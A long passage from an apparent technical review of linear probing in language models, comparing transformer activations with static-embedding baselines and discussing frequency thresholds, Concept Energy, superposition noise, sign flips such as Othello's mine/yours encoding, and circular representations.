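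In another test, Barenholtz removed everything from the transformers' activations that a linear map could predict from the static embeddings. The R² for coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39 in Llama-2, and from 0.76 or more to between 0.20 and 0.29 in Pythia. Removing the same amount of variance in random directions had almost no effect. Most of the information the original probes used was therefore also available in the static embeddings.

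### What a country label is worth

Barenholtz then tested a group oracle, which is given only a place's true country and predicts the average coordinates of that country's training places. It reached an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than either transformer. For historical figures, an oracle given only the century of death reached 1.00 after rounding, because an error of a few decades barely lowers R² when the dates span nearly 2,800 years.

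If only 4% of the variance in latitude lies within countries, a probe that predicts the average latitude of each town's country already reaches an R² of about 0.96, and placing every town perfectly would add only about 0.04. A high R² on places around the world therefore mostly measures how well the probe sorts places by country, and is very weak evidence that the model's activations encode that Lille is north of Lyon.

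Within countries, the probes' predictions were only weakly correlated with the true positions, even for Llama-2 (0.36 for latitude and 0.24 for longitude). Barenholtz replaced each Llama-2 prediction with the average prediction for the place's true country, which discards all the ordering within countries. R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, because averaging removed more error than useful detail.

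A real map should also help a probe locate places in regions missing from its training data. Barenholtz held out each of five continents in turn, and every representation then did worse than always predicting the average of the held-out places. R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude with Llama-2, and −0.31 and −0.74 with Pythia. With the Americas held out, Pythia's median error in longitude was 142 degrees, about the difference in longitude between New York and Karachi.

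Holding out the Americas is a harder test than Gurnee and Tegmark's. When France is held out, Belgium and Spain are still in the training data, so a probe can use shared vocabulary to place French towns roughly. The Americas have few such neighbours, and they lie mostly outside the range of longitudes used for training. The failure shows that the probes didn't find a longitude direction that works worldwide. Llama-2 could still have several regional maps with different coordinate systems.

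### What the transformers add

The strongest evidence against a purely associative explanation is in Barenholtz's own results. Pythia and the article vectors have almost the same R² on coordinates, but Pythia's median error is 1,192 km, compared with 2,448 km for the article vectors. Pythia is usually much more precise, but presumably makes some very large errors. R² gives a lot of weight to such errors, so it hides one of the transformers' advantages.

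Combining the tokens of a name can't explain the gain either. Averaging Pythia's input embeddings over a name's tokens gave an R² of 0.52 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as static embeddings. The rest of Pythia's score came from processing in its layers.

The activations also contain more detail about position within countries than the original probes found. Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that country membership could linearly predict, then fitted a new probe to the rest. Its overall R² was about 0, as expected, but its correlation with position within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude in Llama-2, and to 0.47 and 0.49 in Pythia. A likely reason is that a probe trained on the whole world reduces its error most by telling countries apart, even if it then distinguishes towns within a country less well. Once country membership is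 removed, the probe can only learn where a place lies within its country.

Static embeddings explain only part of this detail. After Barenholtz removed their contribution as well, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39 in Llama-2, and 0.37 and 0.34 in Pythia. He doesn't report the same refitted probe for static embeddings alone, so it is unknown how much better the transformers do. But these correlations make it unlikely that transformers encode hardly any geography below the level of countries. Probes on the transformers also predicted dates better than probes on static embeddings when blocks of centuries were held out, with an R² of 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, but a negative R² for the static embeddings.

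Averaged static embeddings also ignore word order, which matters more for size and speed than for places. "The dog outran the horse" and "The horse outran the dog" contain the same words, so they have the same average, and no probe could tell from it which animal was faster. Barenholtz describes a related problem with scenarios where a quantity changes but the wording barely does, as when a character takes a larger and larger dose of a drug. He says that averaged word vectors can't test these scenarios, and that the scenarios are among the most likely to provide evidence about the model itself.

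His reanalysis of a study of pain shows a milder version of this. Averaged static embeddings separated sentences about pain from control sentences with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for the language models. The static embeddings were worse at separating sentences about pain from sentences about intense positive experiences, with an AUC between 0.66 and 0.71, while the language models still separated the two.

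Transformers don't automatically handle small changes in wording well, though. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) checked whether a sentence's vector was closer to a paraphrase than to a sentence with similar words and a different meaning. Models with 8 and 12 billion parameters, trained to embed sentences, did best when the main object changed. They struggled when only an attribute changed, such as colour or size, or only a relation, such as the relative position of two objects. The test measures overall distance, so a linear probe might still pick out a small but consistent shift for size. But the results suggest that changing the object moves the activations more than changing its size.

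### Predictions for the four concepts

If the ranking comes from word associations, a linear probe should decode location well only when different locations tend to appear with different words. This is true of countries but not of "above" and "below", because the same cup and table can appear in both arrangements. Word associations should therefore not help a probe for relative position, even if the same model's activations predict longitude well.

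The particular action a sentence describes should decode well even from static embeddings, since a sentence about cutting usually contains the verb "cut". *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) argues that reporting bias makes likely and unlikely events hard to tell apart, because writers discuss unusual events at length and leave ordinary ones unstated. This should hurt a probe for what a teacher typically does more than a probe for what the teacher in a given sentence is doing.

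Size should behave like latitude, with a probe separating kinds of things better than it orders members of one kind, just as it separates countries better than it orders places within one. It would put whales above mice because whales and mice appear with different words, but it would do badly at ordering breeds of dog. The prediction for speed depends on whether the label is the speed of an event or the typical speed of an animal or vehicle. Verbs such as "crept" and "sped" should make the speed of an event fairly easy to decode. Typical speed should be harder, because writers rarely mention it and things of the same kind can differ greatly.

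### A static baseline for size and speed

A researcher could test these predictions with Barenholtz's method by fitting the same ridge regression to a small model's activations and to GloVe vectors, using the same words, ratings and train-test split. The activations have more dimensions than the GloVe vectors, which helps the probe, so the researcher should also reduce both to the same number of components. With both at 300 components, Pythia's R² for coordinates fell by only 0.01 to 0.02, so the extra dimensions explain little of its advantage over GloVe in predicting where places are.

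The static score can then serve as the floor in Garg's formula for the share of headroom recovered. For longitude, the scores in the table above show Pythia closing (0.81 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 58% of the gap between GloVe and a perfect score, but (0.81 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79) = 10% of the gap between the article vectors and a perfect score. Because the result depends so much on the static embedding, a comparison between longitude and size should use the same kind for both.

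The next step is a group oracle, which is given only each word's kind (bird, vehicle, tool and so on) and predicts the average size for that kind. If the oracle beats the probe, as it did for countries, refitting the probe with the differences between kinds removed would show whether it can order things within a kind. Holding out all the vehicles would test whether a size direction learned from animals and tools still works on them. Pairs of sentences that use the same words in a different order have identical averaged static vectors, so they would show what the transformer can do when those vectors can't distinguish the sentences.

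Some recent work still lacks a static-embedding control. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) place texts in time by projecting commercial models' embeddings onto an axis from early to late texts, and they report fairly accurate orderings. For their news articles, they compare this axis with one built from articles in random order. This comparison can rule out chance, but it can't rule out differences in word use between early and late articles, which a static embedding would also pick up.

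In the Chinese study of six ratings, static embeddings put the concepts in only partly the same order as the transformer. Word associations could explain the gap between space and action, which was already present in Word2Vec. Fixed associations can't explain why time and emotion overtook action in the small LLaMA2, but the richer associations that a transformer learns from words in context might.

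## The view that the ranking comes from frequency and training

On the view that training decides the ranking, a concept becomes easy to decode linearly when the model has trained on enough examples of it and when information about it helps predict the next word. Location would decode better than speed because models get more training on places, and the gap would depend on the model's size and how long it trained. Two models trained on the same text are exposed to the same word associations, but they may develop different directions if one has more parameters or has trained on more of the text.

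### How prediction could build a direction

For each token, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Let *h* be the final activation, *u*ᵥ the vector that the unembedding uses to score token *v*, and *p*(*v*) the model's probability for *v*. Leaving aside the normalisation step before the unembedding, the loss falls fastest when *h* moves along

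*u*₍next₎ − Σᵥ *p*(*v*)*u*ᵥ

Suppose the text is "She took the train from Lyon to" and the next word is "Grenoble". Training adjusts the weights so that *h* moves towards the vector for "Grenoble" and away from the tokens to which the model wrongly gave probability. Other sentences about Lyon, Nantes or Lille produce similar pushes towards French names and words. Over *n* examples, the part that these pushes share adds up, while the sentence-specific parts partly cancel. If the sentence-specific parts are independent, the shared part grows like *n* and the rest only like √*n*, so four times as many examples would make the shared part twice as large relative to the rest. This is a simplification, because training also adjusts the same weights to predict every other text.

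Training encourages a model to represent an elephant's size only when the next word depends on it. After "The elephant sat on the chair and it", a model that represents size can give more probability to "broke". But in most sentences about elephants, the next word would be much the same if elephants were the size of dogs.

### Linear relational embeddings

The best evidence for this view comes from facts such as which instrument a musician plays. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied how a model gets from the subject of a relation (Miles Davis) to its object (trumpet). Let *s* be the activation at the subject's last token in an earlier layer, and *o* the final activation from which the model predicts the object. For a prompt *c*, such as "Miles Davis plays the", the model computes

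*o* = *F*(*s*, *c*)

*F* runs through many nonlinear layers. The researchers asked whether one linear map could nevertheless stand in for it across all the subjects of a relation. Near any particular subject *s*₀, a first-order approximation gives

*F*(*s*, *c*) ≈ *F*(*s*₀, *c*) + *W*(*s* − *s*₀) = *Ws* + *b*

Here *W* is the Jacobian, a matrix in which each entry gives how much one number in *o* changes when one number in *s* changes slightly. The offset *b* is *F*(*s*₀, *c*) − *Ws*₀. To get one map for the whole relation, they averaged *W* and *b* over eight subjects. The result is the linear relational embedding, *o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*.

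A one-number example shows when this works. Suppose *F*(*s*) = *s*². At *s* = 3 the slope is 6 and *b* is −9, and at *s* = 5 the slope is 10 and *b* is −25. The averages are *W* = 8 and *b* = −17. For a new subject at *s* = 4, the map gives 15, close to the true value of 16. At *s* = 10, it gives 63 instead of 100. If *F* were a straight line, its slope would be the same everywhere and the map would be exact.

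In practice the averaged Jacobian underestimates how much *o* changes, so Hernandez and colleagues multiplied it by a constant (2.25 for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters). They then scored each relation in two ways:

- Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which *Ws* + *b* leads to the same predicted token as the full model.
- Causality is the share of edits that work. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, the researchers take the *o* of a guitarist, call it *o*′, and add *W*⁻¹(*o*′ − *o*) to *s*. The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the model's top prediction. They use an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest directions of *W*, because the weak ones mostly add noise.

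This map comes from the model's own derivatives and, unlike a probe, isn't trained on labels, so it can't introduce a concept that the model doesn't compute. It is also a stricter test than a probe, because a linear probe could succeed on a relation that the model itself reads out nonlinearly.

### Some relations are much more linear than others

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, counting only facts the model got right. Faithfulness in GPT-J was above 60% for just under half of the relations. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) summarise the spread by saying that a linear map can approximate over 80% of cases for a country's largest city, but under 30% for the constellation a star belongs to. The GPT-J scores are 0.92 (faithfulness) and 0.99 (causality) for largest cities, and 0.41 and 0.27 for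 constellations, so the "under 30%" matches the causality score.

| Relation | Distinct answers | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's largest city | 24 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Adjective's superlative | 79 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Object's general kind | 10 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Fruit's outside colour | 9 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Star's constellation | 31 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Person's father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
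| Company's chief executive | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

A relation can score low even when the model predicts many of its facts correctly. GPT-J correctly predicted dozens of chief executives, but none of the linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched its predictions for more than 6% of companies. The relations also ranked similarly in a smaller model, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), where faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.85 with faithfulness in GPT-J.

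Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a model may not be able to encode a relation linearly in one layer when the relation has a huge range of answers, such as the names of people or companies. The table partly supports this, but constellations have about the same causality as fathers, with only 31 answers compared to 968. Superlatives have 79 answers and score almost perfectly. Frequency fits these two cases better, because writers often use words like "biggest" and "fastest" but seldom mention which constellation a star is in.

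### Counting the examples

To test the frequency explanation, Merullo and colleagues took 25 of the factual relations, with about 10,000 different subjects and objects, and counted how often each subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence. They could count exactly for two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, because the developers released the training text in a form that lets researchers rebuild each batch. They measured causality at eight checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), after 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. For GPT-J, they had only the finished model and counts over whole documents.

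A relation's causality score correlated at 0.82 with how often its subjects and objects occurred together, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency and 0.59 for object frequency. How often a fact appears in training therefore seems to matter more than how often its words do. The 0.82 correlation still leaves about a third of the variance between relations unexplained (0.82² ≈ 0.67).

Relations had a mean causality of more than 0.9, which Merullo and colleagues treat as nearly perfectly linear, when their average number of co-occurrences was above about 1,000 for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. Some relations below these thresholds were linear too. In OLMo-7B, the star constellation relation averaged 21 co-occurrences in the whole training set and had a causality of 0.44, but the model still answered 84% of these questions correctly after seeing five examples in the prompt.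 Like speed in the invented animal table, the information was there in a form that a linear map couldn't fully capture.

The thresholds held at every stage of training. If a relation's pairs had co-occurred often enough by the 41-billion-token checkpoint, the relation was very likely to have a good linear map by then. This counts against the idea that linear structure is just a by-product of a model becoming more capable. The evidence is limited, though, because facts that pass 1,000 mentions this early are the most common ones in the language, and they may have good linear maps for other reasons.

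Merullo and colleagues also used the linearity scores to estimate how often a term appeared in the training text. For objects in relations that the estimator hadn't seen, about 70% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count. The model's answer probabilities and accuracy gave almost no useful signal. The estimates for subject-object pairs barely beat always guessing the average, even though pair counts had the strongest correlation with causality. This is partly because the pair counts cluster closely, so guessing the average already does well. Estimates for individual facts are also noisy. The estimator put mentions of Princess Diana at 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and at 131 when it was Prince Harry, while the true count was 27,094.

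### What a higher threshold would mean for small models

OLMo-1B needed about 4,000 co-occurrences, roughly four times as many as OLMo-7B. Over 2 trillion tokens, that is one every 500 million. A relation whose pairs co-occur half as often would pass OLMo-7B's threshold but not OLMo-1B's. If concepts such as size behave the same way, a small model would have clean directions only for the concepts that appear most often in training, and decodability would fall more sharply down the ranking than in a large model. A possible reason is that concepts interfere with one another more when activations have fewer dimensions.

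However, this rests mostly on comparing two models, and Merullo and colleagues say they can't draw conclusions from three. GPT-J is nearly as large as OLMo-7B but needed twice as many examples. GPT-J was trained on a different corpus, and counting over whole documents slightly overstates how often a model sees a pair together. A twofold difference could therefore come from things other than size.

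Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, report a much sharper effect of size. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the fully trained Pythia-12B as it read exam questions from dozens of subjects, and kept the dictionary entries that tracked a recognisable topic. They then rotated the activations of nine smaller Pythia models to match Pythia-12B's as closely as possible, and counted how many of the topic entries became active. Fewer than 5% became active in models with up to 160 million parameters, compared with about 95% at 410 million. The share hardly changed in larger models.

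This jump probably reflects the method more than what small models represent. The dictionary comes from the 12-billion-parameter model, so a small model with good topic directions would still score badly if the rotation failed to align them with the dictionary. The method also counts an entry as active without testing whether it distinguishes topics. Saglam and colleagues' linear classifiers separated most pairs of scientific topics, and their smallest model had only 124 million parameters.

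Researchers who have fitted ordinary probes to models of two sizes have usually found only a small difference in how well the probes decode a concept. Wang and colleagues decoded five statistics about how common words and word sequences are, and the best R² for each differed by at most 0.022 between the fully trained Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. R² varied far more between statistics. In both models, it was about 0.89 for how common a single token is, but only 0.16 to 0.18 for how strongly a token depends on the one two places before it. In the Chinese study of six ratings, probes decoded action barely better from the larger LLaMA2 than from the smaller one. If action is hard to decode from small models because they've had too little training, the results should have improved more with a model five times as large.

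### Concept Energy

On this view, how well a concept can be decoded depends on both how often it appears and how much it helps predict the next token. A concept can appear often without helping much with prediction. Wang and colleagues proposed a measure of how much a concept helps, called Concept Energy.

It starts from the gradient *g* of the next-token loss with respect to an activation. The gradient points in the direction in which a small change to the activation would raise the loss fastest. If *g* lies largely along the directions that a probe uses to read a concept, then prediction at that token is sensitive to those directions. Let *U* be a matrix whose columns are *k* perpendicular unit vectors spanning the probe's directions. Summing over many tokens, the concept's share of the squared gradient is

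π = Σ‖*U*ᵀ*g*‖² / Σ‖*g*‖²

In an activation of *d* numbers, *k* random directions would get a share of *k*/*d* on average. Dividing by this gives a score that allows for probes with different numbers of directions:

engagement = log₂[π / (*k*/*d*)]

Concept Energy is the engagement of the real probe minus the engagement of a control probe trained on random labels for the same words. Suppose an activation has 1,024 numbers and a probe uses 16 directions, so the random share is 1/64. If the real probe's directions hold 1/16 of the squared gradient, its engagement is log₂ 4 = 2. If the control probe's directions hold 1/32, its engagement is 1. Concept Energy is then 1, meaning the real probe's directions hold twice the control's share.

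Wang and colleagues computed Concept Energy for 12 concepts at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, from step 1 to step 143,000. The concepts don't include size or speed, and the closest to location and action are two sets of word classes, one for nouns (such as person, location and artifact) and one for verbs (such as motion and communication). In Pythia-410M from step 64 onwards, median Concept Energy was 0.20 for the noun classes and 0.10 for the verb classes, compared with 0.38 for parts of speech and 1.01 for how common a token is. The loss was therefore somewhat more sensitive to what kind of thing a noun names than to what kind of event a verb names. If space decodes better than action, this view requires that order, but the difference is small and the classes cover much more than places and movements.

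For their main result, the researchers compared when each concept's Concept Energy first clearly peaked with when its decodability, measured as selectivity, rose most steeply. They counted the two as simultaneous if they were less than half a checkpoint apart on a logarithmic scale.

| Concept Energy event | Pythia-410M: earlier / same / later | Pythia-1B: earlier / same / later |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
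| Highest value | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of the total reached | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

The first peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 of the 12 in the larger one. We would expect this order if pressure from the loss builds the direction that a probe later finds. But about 45% of the curves for individual layers have more than one peak, so always choosing the earliest favours the conclusion that energy comes first. The pattern almost disappears if we instead use the point at which half of the total energy has accumulated. The safest reading is that the loss often becomes sensitive to a concept's directions early, and for some concepts stays sensitive long after decodability has levelled off.

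High sensitivity also doesn't guarantee learning. The formula squares the gradient, so gradients that point in opposite directions count as much as gradients that add up. A concept could have high energy even if the gradients from different sentences cancel out and produce no net progress.

The results do show that much of this happens early. In Pythia-1B, Concept Energy for the grammatical and semantic classes mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000, within the first 1% of training. In Pythia-410M, the score of the probe for whether a verb should be singular or plural rose fastest around step 300, and the model's own preference for correct verbs rose fastest around step 1,400. Sawmya and colleagues found that topic entries appeared much later in Pythia-12B. Fewer than 3% were active in the first 1,000 steps, and most appeared between steps 5,000 and 40,000. The two studies measured different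 things, and matching early checkpoints to a dictionary learned from the final one would make any concept seem to appear late.

### Why counting words is not enough

No one in this line of work has changed how often a concept appears in training data and measured the effect on its direction. Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because testing one would require retraining models on altered text. Facts about countries are common, but each also has one short answer and a lot of other text that supports it. Any of these properties could make a relation linear. Training two copies of a small model on corpora that differ only in how often one set of facts appears would settle much of the question of whether frequency is the cause, and with a model of about 100 million parameters it needn't be very expensive.

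Size and speed also differ from the relations that linear relational embeddings are used to test. France has one capital, but an elephant isn't paired with one size word, and a probe for size has to order thousands of things. Hernandez and colleagues note that they didn't test numerical or physical relations. When Merullo and colleagues added eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit, the correlation between co-occurrence and causality in OLMo-7B was 0.42, about half the correlation for facts. They suspect that co-occurrence is a poor measure of how often text conveys commonsense relations.

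Counting the training sequences that contain both words would be a very poor measure for size. "Large" and "small" are among the most common adjectives in English, so they are likely to appear alongside almost any word. Plenty of sequences contain both "mouse" and "large" but don't teach a model how large mice are. Word frequency alone can't explain why size decodes less well than location, because the names of most towns are far rarer than the word "big".

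The view can survive this if the ranking depends on how often the text gives evidence about a particular thing's size, and how often that evidence improves a prediction. This version is more plausible, and it would connect with reporting bias, since writers leave out what readers already know. It's also much harder to measure, and a researcher might call a concept "rarely useful" just because it decodes badly. Concept Energy partly avoids this problem, since researchers can compute it for a size probe without counting words. The directions would still come from the probe, so a bad probe might give misleading energy. In a check on parts of speech, however, probes trained on as little as 1/64 of the data gave peaks 0.98 to 1.14 times as high as those from probes trained on all of it.

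Frequency can also raise a probe's score for reasons unrelated to learning the concept. Token frequency itself decodes extremely well (R² of 0.89), so if a list of large things happens to contain more common words than a list of small things, a size probe can get part of its score from frequency. Yao and colleagues therefore roughly matched the two lists for frequency when they tested size.

### Predictions across sizes and checkpoints

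The most direct test would compare words within one concept, because the labels and scoring then stay the same. If frequency in training matters, a probe should locate Lyon more accurately than a French village and judge the size of a horse more accurately than that of an okapi. The gap between common and rare names should also be wider in a small model than in a large one. The probe would need to be trained on an equal mix of common and rare words, because otherwise it may fit the common ones better.

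The locations of countries and large cities should be easy to decode even in small models and early in training. More parameters and training text should mostly help with obscure places. Gurnee and Tegmark's results are compatible with this, since R² for world coordinates rose only slightly from the smallest Llama-2 model to the largest. But the results don't show which places improved.

Particular actions should also appear early. Verbs are common, and the words that follow "cut" differ a lot from those that follow "carry", so telling verbs apart helps a model predict the text in nearly every sentence. By contrast, scores for ratings of how strongly a word evokes movement barely changed with model size in the Chinese study. This suggests that the scores had levelled off and that something other than a lack of training keeps them low.

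On this view, a larger model or longer training should improve the decoding of size more than that of location, because the model starts out further from having enough practice with size. The prediction for speed again depends on whether the label is the speed of an event or the typical speed of an animal. Words like "crept" and "sped" change what is likely to come next, so the speed of an event should become decodable fairly early. An animal's typical speed seldom affects the next word, so it should become decodable last and improve most with scale.

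Researchers could test this view by fitting probes for the four concepts to the same 19 public Pythia checkpoints that Wang and colleagues used, in models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. If the view is right, probe performance should rise first for location, and the gap between location and size should be widest in the middle of training and then narrow, especially in the larger models. It would be strong evidence against the view if the gap stayed the same after performance on both concepts had leveled off, and was as wide at 12 billion parameters as at 410 million, because neither more training nor more capacity would have narrowed it.

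## The view that poorly decoded concepts are stored weakly or in another form

A model can be trained extensively on a concept and still store it in a way that a linear probe decodes poorly. The concept's direction may be weak relative to the rest of the activation, or it may differ between kinds of objects. The concept's values may lie along a curve. Its direction may also overlap with that of another concept, which the probe then picks up by mistake. Any of these could make size and speed harder to decode than location even with perfect labels, but they predict different results when a researcher changes the model's width, the probe or the label.

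### A faint signal in a crowded activation

When a model packs many features into one activation, a readout of one feature also picks up a little of the others. Suppose a concept has the direction *v*, a vector of length 1. The model adds *v* with strength *s* when the concept is present and leaves it out otherwise. Fifty other features are active at the same time, each with strength 1 and each in its own random direction. When the concept is present, the activation is

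*h* = *sv* + *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*₅₀

and projecting it onto *v* gives

*h·v* = *s* + *u*₁·*v* + *u*₂·*v* + … + *u*₅₀·*v*

In *d* dimensions, the dot product of two random vectors of length 1 has an average of 0 and a variance of 1/*d*. The fifty unwanted terms therefore add noise with a standard deviation of about √(50/*d*). If the concept is present in half the texts and the threshold is *s*/2, then

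accuracy = Φ((*s*/2) / √(50/*d*))

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x* standard deviations above its mean.

| Numbers in the activation | Noise | Accuracy at strength 1 | Accuracy at strength 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 (the smallest GPT-2) | 0.26 | 97% | 72% |
| 4,096 (common at about 7 billion parameters) | 0.11 | over 99.9% | 91% |

Location and speed could both be stored linearly, and speed would still decode worse if its vector were shorter. A short vector is plausible for a concept that seldom helps the model predict the next word. At width 768, the weak concept would have an AUC of 0.80. Yao and colleagues got 0.76 to 0.85 for the size of concrete words. Weak storage could produce scores like theirs, but so could their small training sets.

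The formula includes the number of features active at once, but not the total number in the model. This agrees with the theory of Garg and colleagues, in which the number of features that linear probes can read may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, as long as few are active together.

The percentages depend on the other features pointing in random directions and on a different set of fifty being active in each text. If the same fifty were always active, they would add a constant that the probe's threshold could offset.

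The calculation also uses *v* itself as the probe's weights. A trained probe can do better by choosing weights perpendicular to the features that interfere most, as the size probe in the animal table did with location. If the model had only 500 other features, a probe on an activation of 768 numbers could use weights perpendicular to all of them, which would remove the noise. If the model has *m* equally common features in random directions, and *m* is larger than the width *d*, the best weights multiply the noise by about √(1 − *d*/*m*). For the weak concept at width 768, that raises accuracy from 72% to about 80% if the model has 1,536 features, but only to about 73% if it has 7,680. Finding those weights would also take far more examples than the 179 training words Yao and colleagues had.

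No known study has measured how strongly a model stores size or speed, so it is conjecture that either is stored weakly. A first estimate of *s* for size would be the distance between the average activations of large and small things, if the two groups differ only in size.

### When "big" depends on the category

Whether something is big depends on what it is compared with. *Is the Red Square Big?* (2019) gives the example of Phobos, a big moon of Mars but a small celestial body, whereas Mars is red in any context. The models in that study learned from images and text, and none developed an abstract representation of "big" and "small" that it could combine with other words.

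A label that depends on the category can still be linearly decodable. "Big for its kind" is roughly a thing's size minus the typical size for its category. If the activations represent size in one direction and category in others, a weighted sum can do the subtraction. Broad categories are also the concepts that can be decoded best from small models' activations. Linear decoding becomes difficult when the direction for size changes between categories.

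In this invented example, *h*₂ gives the category, while a positive *h*₁ means big for a mouse but small for an elephant.

| Text | Activation (*h*₁, *h*₂) | Big for its kind | Mouse probe: *h*₁ | Elephant probe: −*h*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| big mouse | (1, 1) | yes | 1 | |
| small mouse | (−1, 1) | no | −1 | |
| big elephant | (−1, −1) | yes | | 1 |
| small elephant | (1, −1) | no | | −1 |

A probe fitted to the mice alone gets both right, and so does one fitted to the elephants alone. Now fit one logistic regression to all four, with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and a constant *b*. Its score should be positive for the big animals and negative for the small ones. Reversing the sign for the small ones, so that positive always means correct, gives

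- big mouse: *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b*
- small mouse: *w*₁ − *w*₂ − *b*
- big elephant: −*w*₁ − *w*₂ + *b*
- small elephant: −*w*₁ + *w*₂ − *b*

These four numbers always sum to zero, so raising one lowers at least one other. Logistic regression penalises a wrong answer more than it rewards an equally confident right one, so its best fit sets all the weights to zero. It then gives every animal a probability of 0.5 and is 50% accurate, compared with 100% within each category. A different straight boundary could get three of the four right. The product *h*₁*h*₂ gets all four right, so a small neural network could decode the concept from the same activations. Speed in the animal table has the same structure.

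Directions that differ but aren't opposite reduce a probe's accuracy less. If the size directions for mice and elephants are perpendicular, a probe can use their sum to read size in both categories. But it also picks up interference along the direction that the current category doesn't use, which adds noise. With ten categories and ten perpendicular directions, the noise is √10 times as large. At width 768, accuracy for a concept of strength 1 would then fall from 97% to about 73%, almost as low as for the weak concept.

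Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, found something like this for hierarchies such as Japan within Eastern Asia within Asia. They studied four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and five domains: locations, research topics, people, organisations and organisms. For each level of the hierarchy in each domain, they built a linear map between a child and its parent, using the averaged Jacobian that Hernandez and colleagues introduced. They tested the maps on whole branches held out from fitting. For example, they fitted maps on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on places in Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, the maps gave the right parent for 76% of locations, 90% of organisms and 69% of research topics.

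Each domain's hierarchy took up about 150 to 250 of the model's 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions, and subspaces from different domains overlapped less than those within a domain. When Sakata and colleagues applied one domain's map to another in Llama 3.1 8B, it still picked the right parent fairly often. But edits based on the map changed the model's predictions much less often than they did within the original domain, and almost never for some pairs of domains. The accuracy result is evidence against sign flips, because a reversed direction would have pushed accuracy below chance. It is consistent with directions that are partly shared across domains and partly specific to each one.

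The direction that encodes longitude may also vary by region, since Barenholtz's probes failed on continents missing from their training data. Longitude still has one of the highest decoding scores in a small model, so a direction that varies between categories doesn't necessarily make a concept hard to decode.

Researchers have measured size along both a single axis and separate axes for different categories. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) places every noun on one line from "small" to "large". *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) builds an axis for each category, such as whale minus ant for animals, and compares the order of items along it with the human ratings that Grand and colleagues used. Size would have a common direction if whale minus ant pointed the same way as the large-minus-small difference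 for vehicles.

Grand and colleagues' results give some evidence that a property's direction keeps the same sign across categories, at least in static embeddings. They used the same antonym axis for a property in every category, so frequent sign flips would have made many of the correlations with human ratings negative. The median correlation was clearly positive, although the sign could still have flipped for size in particular categories.

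### The Othello board

A network trained on Othello, a board game where players take turns placing black and white discs, provides a real case of a sign flip. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a GPT with eight layers and 512 numbers per activation to predict legal moves from only the list of moves so far. They then fitted probes to predict whether each tile was black, white or empty.

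Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20% at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% they got on an untrained network. Using small neural networks as probes reduced the error to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network represents the board nonlinearly.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the trained network but changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was.

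| Probe and labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Neural network: black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also relabelled the tiles this way and found that a linear probe succeeded even on a one-layer version of the network.

Black is "mine" on odd moves and "yours" on even moves, so the direction for black reverses at every move, just as the size direction did between mice and elephants. The reversal also explains why the linear probe got 75% instead of 50%. About half the tiles are empty on average, and a linear probe can identify them. If it guesses the colour of the rest, its accuracy is 50% + 25% = 75%.

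Edits to the activations confirmed that the new directions affect the network's predictions. Adding a "mine" or "yours" vector made the network predict moves that suit the altered board. Its predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for Li and colleagues' nonlinear edits and 2.72 with no edit.

Elhage and colleagues point out that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. A language model might, for example, store speed relative to other animals of the same kind, or size relative to other objects in a scene. A probe for speed in kilometres per hour or size in metres would then score poorly. This is speculative, and the right label will be harder to guess for language than for a game with fixed rules.

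### Circles and other curves

A model can also spread one concept over several dimensions. Suppose it stores the months at equal distances around a circle, with month *k* at

(cos(2π*k*/12), sin(2π*k*/12))

When the months lie on a circle, a linear probe for the month's number, from 1 to 12, reaches an R² of only 0.63, because December and January are neighbours on the circle but 11 apart in the label. A linear probe would still recover both coordinates of the circle perfectly, and a linear classifier would identify March every time, since a straight line separates any one of the twelve points from the others.

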